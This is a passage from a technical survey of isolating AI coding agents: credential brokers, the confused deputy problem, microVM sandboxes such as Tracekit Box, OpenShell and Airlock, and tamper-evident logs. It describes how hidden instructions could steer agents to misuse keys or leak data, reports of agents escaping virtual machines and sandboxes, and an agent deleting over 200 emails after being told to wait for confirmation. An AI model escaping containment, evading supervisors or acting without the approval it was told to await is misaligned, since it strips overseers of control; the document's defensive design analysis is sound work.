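| Brokered token with rules on method and path | The copy is useless away from the broker | Only the listed operations in that repository |

Both brokered arrangements protect the key, but they differ in what happens when the agent misuses the code host. A token that allows a push may also allow the agent to delete branches or overwrite the project's history. A web request has a method, which broadly indicates whether it reads, creates, changes or deletes something, and a path, which identifies the item. fnox's documentation shows a rule that inserts a GitHub token only into requests that read, create or update, and only for repositories belonging to one named owner.

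That rule covers GitHub's programming interface, but not Git itself. Over HTTPS, Git uses the POST method, which usually means creating something, both to download a repository and to push to it. Cloudflare's announcement includes a simple handler that allows only GET requests, which normally just read data. It would block pushes, but it would also stop Git from downloading code. Downloads and pushes use different URL paths, so a rule that checks the path can allow one without the other. Even this rule cannot limit the agent to one branch, because Git puts the branch name in the request body. The broker would have to read the body, or the developer could use the code host's settings to protect the other branches.

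Rules on paths also depend on the broker and the service interpreting each path the same way. Otherwise, the broker may approve one operation while the service performs another, much like the hostname mismatch in Claude Code's proxy. According to *Proxy routing rules*, Varlock, another secrets manager, addresses this by converting each path to a standard form, checking that form and forwarding exactly what it checked. It rejects paths it cannot interpret with certainty.

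### What the broker cannot see

Even the strictest of these rules does not control what the branch contains, and Nous Research says its proxy does not prevent data from leaking through allowed hosts. The proxy's log shows that a request took place, but only after the data has left.

An agent can also misuse an approved service without any attacker. *Secure Access Control for AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) cites a February 2026 report by an AI safety director at Meta that her OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox after she had told it to wait for confirmation. A broker that checked only the destination would have supplied the key for every deletion.

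Computer scientists call the underlying weakness the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's folder. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

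Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until somebody gave the compiler permission to write in the folder. The compiler used the company's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file.

A broker is in much the same position, because it adds the developer's authority to a request that the sandbox composed and cannot tell whether the request serves the developer's task or the hidden instruction. In some designs, an agent could also trick the broker into revealing the key. Varlock gives the example of an agent that asks an allowed mail service to send a message containing the placeholder. A broker that replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared would put the real key in the email. Varlock therefore replaces placeholders only in headers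 by default, and a developer can narrow this to one named header. Placeholders elsewhere go out unchanged and are harmless.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not have given it one for the billing records, which the user had no right to change. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same solution for agents.

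For the push, the nearest equivalent is a placeholder that stands for permission to push to one repository and nothing else. The agent could not then use the developer's wider authority against another repository by changing an address. The analogy is limited because Hardy's compiler worked as intended and lacked only a way to keep two authorities apart, while an agent that follows a hidden instruction can misuse the authority that the developer meant it to have.

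### Giving the broker less to be confused with

The simplest way to limit the damage is to give the token a narrower scope. If the code host issues a token that works for only one repository, the host enforces that limit even if the broker has a flaw.

Not every service offers tokens that narrow. Cloudflare argues that a handler can supply the missing limits, because the customer can write whatever rules they want. Some rules require the broker to inspect more than the request's address. Requests in GraphQL, a query language that many services use, all go to the same path. Desai says that Onyx Craft, his company's agent product, therefore reads the request body to find out which operation it contains. iron-proxy can apply rules to an agent's tool calls over the Model Context Protocol. One of its examples allows the agent to create issues only in two named repositories.

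Hardy's experience suggests that such rules become hard to manage. At Tymshare, each new condition that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that people had good reason to run. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. A short list of permitted operations, with everything else refused, is probably easier to check than a long list of dangerous ones. Varlock recommends such a list once a developer knows what the agent needs.

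Short lifetimes help most when the sandbox has to hold a token. With a workload identity token, the agent proves which job it belongs to and exchanges that proof for a short-lived access token. Cloudflare notes that many services do not accept this proof, so the platform has to build its own exchange. The agent also holds a working access token until it expires, and a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse it within seconds. When a broker holds the token, a short lifetime mainly limits the damage if someone breaks into the broker. It is more useful to withdraw the agent's access as soon as it finishes the step that needed it.

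A person can also approve each write. According to Desai, an administrator of Onyx Craft chooses whether the proxy allows each action, refuses it or asks the user. If it must ask, the proxy holds the request before adding any credential and shows the user what the request contains, such as the recipients and text of an email. The request fails if nobody answers. Actions that the proxy does not recognise also require approval. An administrator can approve actions in advance for a scheduled job, but the approval lasts only while that job runs.

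Desai admits that people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without reading them, so he recommends letting the agent read freely and asking only about writes. The example job would then need one approval, for the push. GitProxy, an open-source project from the financial industry group FINOS, similarly lets another person review changes that a developer or agent pushes to it, and approve or reject them before they reach the code host. This review is close to Lampson's masking, and like masking, it depends on what the reviewer notices.

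### Requests that a broker struggles to handle

Programs that use certificate pinning accept only a particular certificate or authority built into them, so they reject the broker's certificate. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists these programs as unsupported, along with language runtimes that do not trust the broker's authority and older applications that must read a real key from a file or the environment. The operator can let their traffic through without decrypting it, but the broker then cannot add a key or check what the request does.

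Other programs do not use HTTP. Vercel, which also runs sandboxes, says that an HTTP proxy breaks the protocols of databases such as Redis and Postgres. Its firewall instead reads the hostname from the unencrypted start of each connection. The firewall can then control where the traffic goes, but it cannot insert a key this way because the rest of the connection is encrypted. A push over SSH has the same problem, and the fix is again to switch the project to HTTPS.

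Even over HTTPS, Git usually encodes the username and token together for Basic authentication, so a simple search for the placeholder text does not find it. The virtual machine software from Earendil Works supports placeholders in this encoded form by default, and Varlock can write the whole authentication header itself. fnox also limits each request and response to 10 MiB, which is too small for downloading many repositories.

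The broker has no placeholder to replace in requests to Amazon's cloud, because the secret key never appears in them. The client uses the key to calculate a signature from the request's contents, and Amazon checks the signature. If the broker changed a signed part of the request, the signature would no longer match, so the broker does the signing instead. In NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, which documents part of its OpenShell sandbox software, the client signs with placeholder keys, and the proxy removes that signature and signs again with the real ones. To sign the body, the proxy has to store it first, up to a limit of 10 MiB. For larger uploads, it can sign only the headers. It does not support uploads in which the client signs each piece separately.

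When the broker signs requests, neither the agent nor the service receives the secret key. Hermes's documentation still lists Amazon's signed requests as not covered, but iron-proxy's release notes show that newer versions can sign them.

With an ordinary token, the service receives the real key and could send it back. Some services have debugging pages that repeat a request's headers in the response. If the agent can reach such a page through the broker, it can read the key that the broker inserted. fnox searches responses for real keys and replaces them with the placeholder. Varlock also removes them, and for Basic authentication it searches for the encoded form too. This works only if the broker recognises the key in the form the service returns, and Varlock describes the measure as "defense-in-depth, not a boundary". Restricting the key to the few paths the job needs is more dependable,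 provided none of them repeats what it receives.

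## Tracekit Box: a virtual machine for each agent

If a credential broker shares a kernel with the agent, a flaw in that kernel would expose the broker's keys. Running the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel removes that direct route. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that starts a new virtual machine for each job, runs the credential broker outside it, and keeps a signed record of what crosses the boundary.

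### What the code inside can attack

Programs in a container send requests, called system calls, directly to the host's kernel to open files, start processes or send data. A filter can block some of these calls, but a strict filter breaks ordinary software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls, while a trivial program needs 15. Each call the filter allows gives an attacker a way to reach the kernel that protects the host.

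*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from containers. One, Dirty Pipe, was in the Linux kernel and let an unprivileged program write to memory it should only have been able to read. Another was in runc, the program that starts containers, so a container's trusted computing base includes more than the kernel. Moore and Zenla both work for Edera, which makes competing virtual machine software.

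Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. According to *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025), gVisor's Sentry component handles most of the container's system calls, and its Gofer component passes file requests to the host. The paper ranks gVisor below virtual machines because the host's kernel still handles some calls. An attacker would normally need one flaw in gVisor and then another in the host's kernel, and would have fewer system calls through which to reach that kernel.

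A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the design assumes that the code inside may take control of that kernel. To reach the host, the code has to attack either the virtual machine monitor, a host program that provides the machine's virtual disk and other devices, or KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. QEMU, a general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon built for its cloud services, had about 50,000 in 2020. It is smaller mainly because it leaves out devices those services don't need, such as USB, sound and video.

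KVM adds about 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker also relies on the rest of the host's kernel for work such as scheduling. A microVM therefore still fails Anderson's condition about size, but an attacker can reach much less of the code. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers microVMs stronger than containers but says that how they compare with Seatbelt, the macOS framework that Claude Code uses, depends on the threat model.

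### Start-up times and running costs

Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker, with a minimal guest kernel, starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per machine. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) reports that starting a Firecracker machine took 700 to 1,300 milliseconds inside the software that production services use to manage containers, partly because the machine also had to mount a disk holding the application.

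Two later comparisons come from developers of rival systems. Moore and Zenla timed the full start of a container on an eight-core server, with the images already on disk. *Nanvix* (2026) reports tests on a 20-core server, timed from sending a request to a tiny web server that was not yet running until the reply arrived.

| Barrier | Moore and Zenla, mean of 5 runs | *Nanvix*, median of 1,000 runs |
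| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary process | Not measured | 3 ms |
| Docker container | 572 ms | Not measured |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 161 ms |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms | 1,055 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | Not measured | 69 ms |

A startup delay of a second or two matters little for a job that lasts several minutes. It would matter if the harness started a new machine for every command, because a single Python command may run for only 50 milliseconds, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out.

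How much isolation slows a running agent depends on what the agent does. In Moore and Zenla's processor test, Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine, performed within half a per cent of one another. But compiling the Linux kernel took at least one and a half times as long under gVisor or Kata as under Docker. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40 per cent on sequential file reads. This was negligible for agents that mostly waited for a model to reply. It would probably matter more for a coding agent that builds and tests software.

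### What runs inside the box and what runs outside

Tracekit Box uses Firecracker on a Linux host. The virtual machine contains the agent, everything it starts, the guest kernel and a small helper program that runs commands and forwards web traffic. The harness can run there too, and Box's GitHub Action starts Claude Code or Codex inside the virtual machine. Ghosh assumes that an attacker controls everything in the machine, including the helper.

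The host runs an egress proxy and Box's daemon, a background program that manages the virtual machines. It also holds the real keys and the developer's project folder. A separate program on the host, the signer, allows or refuses requests and signs the record. The signer comes from Tracekit, an earlier project of Ghosh's. The virtual machine has no connection to the signer.

The virtual machine has no network card and exchanges data with the host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two. Box uses this channel to send commands in, receive web requests and supply the machine's settings once at start-up. Programs inside cannot look up domain names themselves, which prevents them from leaking data through name servers. Cloudflare's sandboxes may allow this leak.

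Box gives the machine a copy of the project, without the Git history or files that usually hold credentials. Changes come back as a patch, a file that lists the differences. In the example job, the developer can then do the push instead of the agent, so the box needs neither access to the code host nor its token.

| Route out | What Box checks | What the signer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command started from the host | Settings that could change which program runs | Allows or refuses the exact command line |
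| Outbound connection | Allowlist, address and server name | Allows or refuses each connection |
| Use of a key | Approved host and header | Signs a note of each use |
| Request to a model provider | The same as for any connection | Allows or refuses the connection, and signs a note of each request the proxy can read |
| Changed file | Whether Git reads the patch the same way as Box | Allows or refuses each file before Box writes any |

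As in other brokers, the agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key.

If the signer is not running, the daemon does not start. If the signer stops responding later, Box refuses every subsequent command, connection and file. Claude Code, by contrast, runs without a sandbox by default when its sandbox cannot start.

### Installing the package in a box

For the example job, the developer allows the npm registry and the model provider, then tells Box to start the harness. The signer checks that one command. It does not check npm when the agent starts it later, because Box does not examine programs started inside the machine. npm's request to the registry then goes through these steps:

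1. npm sends the request to the helper, which passes it through vsock to the proxy on the host.
2. The proxy finds the registry on the allowlist, looks up its address and refuses the connection if the address is private, belongs to the host or is one where cloud servers publish credentials.
3. The signer applies its rules to the connection and signs its decision.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, so a second lookup cannot lead somewhere else.
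5. The proxy reads the unencrypted start of the connection and requires the server name there to match the host npm requested. It then forwards the traffic.

If a destination is not on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its name only after the signer allows the connection and a person on the host machine then approves it, because the lookup itself could leak data. If nobody approves within two minutes, the connection fails.

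Ghosh says that Box prevents domain fronting, but this seems too strong for Box's default settings. By default, the proxy decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a key. The registry is not one of these hosts, so the proxy could not detect a different site's name inside the encrypted request. A stricter setting decrypts traffic to every allowed host, but it breaks programs that use certificate pinning.

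Once npm has downloaded the package, its install script runs inside the virtual machine. A malicious script would not find the developer's home folder or any real keys there. It could reach the network only through the proxy, and a request to the attacker's address would wait for an approval that the developer has no reason to give. Taking control of the guest kernel would not give the script any other route out. The script could still change the copy of the project, and those changes would be in the patch.

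Ghosh tested a similar installation inside Box, using pip to install a Python package. It succeeded in 2.25 seconds, but Ghosh did not time the same installation outside Box, so the figure does not show how much time Box adds.

### What the signed record proves

At the end of a job, Box exports the signed record as a single file, which anyone with a small accompanying trust file can check offline. The record contains each decision with details such as the command line, the destination, or the name and digest (a short value calculated from the contents) of a changed file. Other entries, including the box's settings and each use of a key, appear only as digests, so a reader can confirm that they have not changed but cannot read them. The signer links the entries so that the check fails if anyone alters one.

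The check shows that the record has not changed since the signer signed it. It does not show that the record was true to begin with or that the job was harmless. In every run Ghosh reports, the signer used the same account as the daemon, so any other program under that account could have signed false entries. If the signer had its own account, only the machine's administrator and whoever controlled that account could do this. Keeping the signer on another computer would protect it better, but the first version of Box does not support this. The record also cannot prove that the job ran in a box.

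Ghosh published the record of a demonstration in which a person, not an agent, typed the commands. It holds 102 entries, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections but blocked none, and a warning on every connection would not help a reviewer find a bad one. Box itself made the only two refusals, one for a host that nobody had approved and one for the address where cloud servers publish credentials.

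### The developer's own tests

The results come from the project's own automated tests, run on a GitHub-hosted Linux machine on 26 October 2026. All 13 checks of a running box passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the image and start the virtual machine. They confirmed, for example, that the virtual machine had no network card, that Box refused connections to the cloud credentials address, and that a key reached its approved host but could not be sent in the wrong header. The signer also refused a command to shut down. A separate test confirmed that the daemon would not start without a signer.

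Each check covers one typical case. To look for less obvious ones, the project used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzzing found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and all have since been fixed. The most serious was a mismatch in how software read the address in a request, similar to the hostname flaw in Claude Code's proxy. This mismatch could have sent a real key to another site while the record showed only the approved one.

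Ghosh acknowledges the tests' limits. He did not measure start-up time, the proxy's speed or the delay the signer adds to each connection, and he used only one host with a handful of boxes. Nobody has told a capable agent to escape from a box. Ghosh mentions three rounds of independent review but does not name the reviewers, and no outside group appears to have reproduced the results, although the code is public. The tests are therefore good evidence that the controls work in cases the developer anticipated, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who searches for other cases.

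### Throwing the machine away

By default, a box lasts for at most an hour. When it stops, Box closes its network connections and saves the patch on the host. Nobody can restart the machine. Anything the agent wrote outside the project copy was only in the machine's memory, so it disappears.

Disposing of the virtual machine after each job removes changes that could otherwise affect a later session. A malicious install script could replace a common command, alter a shell startup file or leave a process running, but none of these would survive the job. Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Disposal reduces the damage because a successful attack on one job does not carry over to the next through the machine. It cannot bring back data that has already left the machine or undo an action at an outside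 service.

The drawback is that every job starts from nothing and may have to download its tools again. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a container with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready for work when its image was not yet on the machine. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held the packages took 15 of those seconds.

A snapshot avoids most of this delay. It saves the memory of a running environment so that later copies can start from that point. When Sivaraman and colleagues restored snapshots that each had one of the three packages already loaded, the environment was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Their system makes a fresh copy for each run and destroys it afterwards. The system uses containers, but Firecracker machines can also start from snapshots.

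A snapshot limits lasting damage only if someone takes it before untrusted code runs. If the snapshot contains a malicious package or a real key left in memory, every copy will too. Developers will also find it hard to include every package an agent will need. In 30.8 per cent of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent used new packages after its first step. A developer may therefore have to keep the registry open during the job, even when starting from a good snapshot. The first version of Box does not support snapshots.

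### What a separate kernel leaves open

The virtual machine monitor may itself have flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded against an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and he agrees that such a machine will not contain a capable agent. According to the account, even a virtual display gives an attacker more to exploit. Firecracker has no display, which helps, but its remaining devices may still have flaws.

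An escape from the monitor could be especially damaging in Box. Firecracker comes with a tool called the jailer, which confines the monitor's process on the host. Box does not yet use it, and Ghosh calls it the most important missing protection. Without it, the monitor runs under the daemon's account, restricted only by a system-call filter. In the setup Ghosh tested, the signer uses that account too, so an agent that escaped could approve its own connections and sign false records unless the filter stopped it.

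Folders that the host shares with the virtual machine are another gap. Many virtual machine tools let the agent work directly in the developer's project folder, so changes appear on both sides at once. Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, aims to protect only the host files that the developer has not shared, so an agent could change the Git hooks in a shared project. Claude Code's sandbox keeps those hooks read-only. Box avoids the problem by copying the project and checking the patch.

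A separate kernel also does not restrict what permitted services do. Box can allow access to a public service that fetches packages for the Go programming language. That service will contact whatever host a package's name specifies, so an agent could put project data in the name and have the service send it to a domain an attacker owns. Ghosh acknowledges this transitive access and says the only remedy is a smaller allowlist.

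The agent's work also has to leave the machine to be useful, and the developer will probably run it. Box requires explicit consent before a patch changes certain files that other software acts on automatically, such as automated build instructions and code editor settings. It cannot do the same for the project's own code and tests, because changing them is the agent's job. An altered test is therefore still dangerous when the developer runs it in an ordinary terminal, as it is with Claude Code's sandbox.

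The package is a risk in the same way. The agent adds it to the project's list of required packages to fix the test, and that change comes back in the patch. When the developer next runs `npm install` in an ordinary terminal, npm downloads the package again and runs its install script on the developer's computer, outside the virtual machine that contained it the first time.

Ghosh's example for GitHub deals with this by dividing the work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in a box, with access to the model provider. The second runs the code the agent wrote but holds no secrets. The third holds the token that can change the repository but runs none of the repository's code. A developer working locally could do something similar by installing the package and running the tests in a second disposable machine before pushing the branch. But if nobody notices that the package is malicious,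 its install script will still run on the computer of anyone who later installs the project outside a disposable machine.

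## OpenShell and Airlock: moving the supervisor out of the agent's machine

In the setup Ghosh tested, an agent that escaped from its virtual machine might take over the signer, the program that approves the agent's connections. Many agent systems have a similar component, called a supervisor, which applies policy to file and network requests while the agent runs.

Two designs from 2026 try to put the supervisor out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA's OpenShell, open-source software for running agents under a policy, moved the supervisor out of the agent's sandbox. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft that adapts OpenShell to run the supervisor in a second virtual machine, which the processor protects from both the agent and the host computer.

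### The parts of OpenShell

OpenShell has four main parts:

- The gateway is the only part that users deal with. Through it they create an agent, supply its policies and credentials, and exchange messages with it.
- The supervisor decides which of the agent's requests to allow. The gateway starts a separate one for each agent.
- The broker is a small process inside the sandbox. It has no administrator rights, and it starts the agent as its child.
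- The compute driver sets up the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers.

Despite its name, OpenShell's broker does not hold the user's keys. The supervisor does the work of a credential broker.

In an earlier design of OpenShell, described in NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, received credentials there and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that gained full control of the sandbox would also have controlled the supervisor and had its credentials. The current design, described on NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, keeps both the supervisor and the real credentials outside the agent's workload.

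### Seccomp, Landlock and the outer fence

Suppose the agent in the example job runs `npm install` under OpenShell. The request to the package registry goes through these steps:

1. npm makes a system call that asks the kernel for a network connection.
2. Seccomp, the Linux feature that filters system calls, intercepts this one and hands it to the broker.
3. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor, which compares the destination with the policy.
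4. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor opens it and relays the data in both directions.

npm never has its own connection to the registry, and the package's install script cannot open one either. For web traffic that an operator has configured it to inspect, the supervisor can also allow a read and refuse a write at the same service.

With this method, the program makes its usual system call and does not have to be designed to work with a supervisor. Unlike Hermes's proxy and simedw's, the method does not rely on environment variables.

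Landlock limits which files the agent can access. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) describes it as a kernel feature that lets any process restrict itself, even without administrator rights. The broker applies a list of permitted paths to the agent, and the kernel refuses access to any other path. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* says an operator must recreate the sandbox to change the file rules but can change the network rules while the agent runs.

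The broker would be a weak barrier by itself, because it runs in the sandbox with the agent. It also has to interpret each system call it intercepts exactly as the kernel does, and any difference may let an attacker bypass it. The compute driver therefore adds an outer fence, which blocks every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. If the agent disabled the broker, it could still reach the network only through the supervisor. The fence does the same job as the firewall rules in simedw's production setup, and the broker mainly lets ordinary programs work behind the fence.

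If the sandbox and the supervisor are two containers on one computer, all these limits and the secrecy of the supervisor's keys depend on a shared kernel. OpenShell can also use virtual machines, but then the host must keep the agent and the supervisor apart. Anyone who controls the host can read or change both.

### Two confidential virtual machines

Airlock addresses which protections still hold if the agent takes over its own kernel or the host is hostile. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that both can happen at once and that the agent and the host may cooperate. They were responding partly to OpenAI's reports of agents that escaped their sandboxes during training.

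An ordinary virtual machine (VM) has no protection from its host, which can read all its memory. The processor prevents the host from accessing a confidential VM's memory and processor state. Airlock uses Arm's version of this protection, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). A small piece of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls which memory each confidential VM can use. The host still supplies the memory and decides when each VM runs.

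Running OpenShell in a single confidential VM would keep the host out, but an agent that took over the VM's kernel would also control the supervisor. Airlock therefore uses two confidential VMs. The workload VM contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker, while the Airlock VM contains the supervisor, the gateway, the compute driver and the real credentials.

Virtual machines normally reach disks and networks through virtual devices that the host provides, which would let the host see and alter the agent's requests. In Airlock, the second virtual machine provides the devices instead. The workload VM has only two routes to files and networks, a socket device and a file-system device, and both exchange data with the Airlock VM through shared memory. The firmware sets this up as follows:

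1. Each virtual machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its measurement, a hash of its initial state, including the kernel.
2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements match the machines that are running.
3. It gives those two machines, and no others, access to the shared memory.
4. It removes any memory that the workload VM shares with the host and prevents it from sharing more.

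Neither the host nor the workload VM can change an accepted policy.

The user then creates an agent through the gateway, as in ordinary OpenShell. The compute driver uses a small launcher program in the workload VM to start the sandbox, and the supervisor connects to the broker in that VM. The Airlock VM accepts no connections from the workload VM, so a compromised workload VM has fewer services to attack.

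### After the agent takes over its kernel

If the package's install script uses a kernel flaw to take control of the workload VM, seccomp, Landlock and the container no longer restrict it, and it can impersonate the broker. But the VM has no network card, so the script would have to send a request to the supervisor to contact the attacker's address. The supervisor treats every request from the workload VM as untrusted and would refuse this one. The script cannot read the real keys either, because they are in the Airlock VM's memory. Even if it found another route to the network, it would have only placeholders for them.

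The workload VM has no disk of its own. The Airlock VM stores the workload VM's files, including those of its operating system, and checks requests for them against a file policy. The user writes this policy once, and Landlock applies it inside the sandbox while the Airlock VM applies it outside. The Airlock VM does not follow links that lead out of the folder it shares, so it should avoid the kind of link flaw that affected Claude Code.

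Abdollahi and colleagues claim that the network and file policies remain effective after a complete takeover of the workload VM. That seems too strong for the file policy. The Airlock VM applies different file rules to different user accounts, and it relies on the workload VM's kernel to identify the account making each request. A compromised kernel could present the agent's request as coming from the administrator account. The Airlock VM would then apply the standard rules for that account instead of the user's narrower rules for the agent. Anyone who wants to keep a file from a compromised agent should therefore leave it out of the shared folder.

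### Checking which supervisor is running

An outside party can check the arrangement through attestation by sending a challenge. The firmware returns a token that includes the challenge, so nobody can pass off an old token as new. The token identifies the workload VM paired with the Airlock VM and the software the Airlock VM started with. It also shows that only those two machines share the memory and that the workload VM cannot share memory with the host. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy.

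Attestation shows that the expected supervisor started. The supervisor could still have flaws or have been taken over since, and attestation does not test whether the agent is honest.

### A log that a compromised supervisor cannot rewrite

To preserve evidence if the supervisor is compromised, Airlock stores its log in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. A program in the Airlock VM records each policy in force, the file operations, the connections the sandbox opens, and the connections and name lookups that leave the Airlock VM. Each record contains a hash of the previous one. The program sends the records in batches, each with a digest, and stores the signed receipt that the service returns. An attacker who later took over the Airlock VM could add false entries but could not alter the earlier ones.

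A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the service accepts its record. File operations don't wait, and the program normally sends their records every two seconds. A takeover could therefore lose the last few seconds of records for file operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups. When nothing is happening, the program sends an entry every ten seconds so that an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

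Each entry in the outside service holds up to 8 KiB. If a batch is larger, the service receives the batch's digest, as many records as fit, and a count of the rest. Someone who took over the Airlock VM could destroy the details of the remaining records but could not hide that they had existed.

Tracekit Box's signed record cannot prove that a job ran in a box. Airlock's log begins with the attestation token, which is tied to the key used to write the entries, so an auditor can check which software wrote them. The network records still contain only details such as the destination, so they would not reveal project data hidden in the pushed branch.

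### Measurements on a substitute board

Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a processor that supported CCA when they built Airlock. They checked that the system worked in QEMU, which can emulate the missing hardware, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ board, with software imitating CCA. The timings are therefore approximate, and no experiment shows the hardware protection withstanding an attack.

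| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal to the other machine and back, median | Signals sent through the host | 9.9 microseconds, down from 38.5 |
| 64-byte message and reply, median | Two programs in one virtual machine | 30.9 microseconds, down from 35.3 |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | Two programs in one virtual machine | 374.5 microseconds, up from 171.8 |
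| Socket throughput | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51 to 70% lower |
| Direct 4 KB writes | Workload VM using the disk itself | 13% lower throughput, 14% higher latency |
| Direct 1 MB reads and writes | Workload VM using the disk itself | Throughput 3 to 6% lower for reads, 10% lower for writes |
| 4 KB writes, each saved to disk before the next | Workload VM using the disk itself | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |

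When one virtual machine puts data in the shared memory, it has to notify the other. Airlock's firmware does this without involving the host, while the same notification takes 38.5 microseconds through the host. OpenShell needs no such notification when it runs in one virtual machine, so the signalling result does not mean that Airlock is faster than OpenShell.

Despite the loss of socket throughput, even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second. The board's network card is rated at 2.5, so it would normally limit a download before the link between the virtual machines did. File access was mostly close to the baseline because the workload VM keeps recently used data in its own memory. Programs that save each small write to disk, as many databases do, would be noticeably slower.

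Abdollahi and colleagues also ran 12 tasks with OpenClaw, six times each, and compared Airlock with unmodified OpenShell in one confidential VM. The average task took 91.4 seconds under Airlock and 85.7 under OpenShell, an increase of 7 per cent. The agent spent most of that time waiting for the model. The time spent on the machine itself rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The 7 per cent figure is rough because the agent did not take the same steps in every run. For example, disk-heavy tasks finished 4 per cent faster under Airlock, but the agent also took fewer steps in them.

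Those figures leave out the log. With the log included, the average task took 95.0 seconds, about 11 per cent longer than under OpenShell. Each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the outside service, and the average task opened nearly 15 such connections.

All the file and task baselines already ran in a confidential VM, so the results measure the overhead of splitting the system in two, not of moving from an ordinary VM to Airlock.

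The main file tests also ran without protection for stored data. CCA protects only memory, so a hostile host could still read or alter the disk, or replace its contents with an older copy. Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding an encrypted file system that detects such changes. Large reads slowed from 112 to 14 MB per second even without Airlock's split, because the board's chip has no hardware support for encryption. They expect a much smaller slowdown on current Arm processors, which have that support.

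### A smaller target, but more firmware

Under Airlock, an agent that breaks into the host does not gain the keys or control of the policy, though it might with an ordinary microVM. The policy and keys do not depend on the host's kernel, the virtual machine monitor or the host's other software.

They depend instead on the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock VM, including a complete Linux kernel. This is still too much code to check by Anderson's standard, but the agent can reach only a small part of it, mainly the programs behind the two devices and the calls that the firmware accepts. Airlock adds 629 lines to the Realm Management Monitor and about 8,800 to the software in the Airlock VM.

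By default, the Airlock VM's kernel processes socket data from the workload VM because this is faster. A flaw in this code could give an attacker direct control of the kernel, which protects the policies and keys. Airlock can use an ordinary program instead, which is slower but would probably contain such a flaw better. A flaw in the firmware could be worse, because the same firmware protects every confidential VM on the computer.

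The tradeoff seems worthwhile for an operator who expects the agent to attack the host, because it exposes much less code to the agent. But this is a judgement about the design, since Abdollahi and colleagues support their security claims with analysis rather than attempts to break in.

Airlock also needs changes that its users cannot make alone. The researchers could modify the Realm Management Monitor because Arm's reference version is open source, but the firmware on a commercial computer normally comes from its manufacturer. Intel and AMD processors also support confidential VMs, but Abdollahi and colleagues say that a version for either would need the company's cooperation. An Intel version would require changes to Intel's own trusted module, and the researchers expect AMD's technology to be harder to adapt. Alternatively, the agent could run in a VM nested inside the supervisor's, using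 features that both companies already offer.

### NVIDIA's second supervisor

NVIDIA protects against a compromised supervisor by adding a second one on separate hardware. Its Sentry software runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles a server's network traffic and has its own processor. NVIDIA (2026) says this unit sits on the server's only path to the model in its Vera Rubin systems. Sentry can therefore watch the agent's exchanges with the model, and it keeps working if the agent takes over the server.

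NVIDIA claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026). That depends on Sentry recognising the attempt. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that NVIDIA has given few details of how this works and that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers, whereas anyone can use OpenShell.

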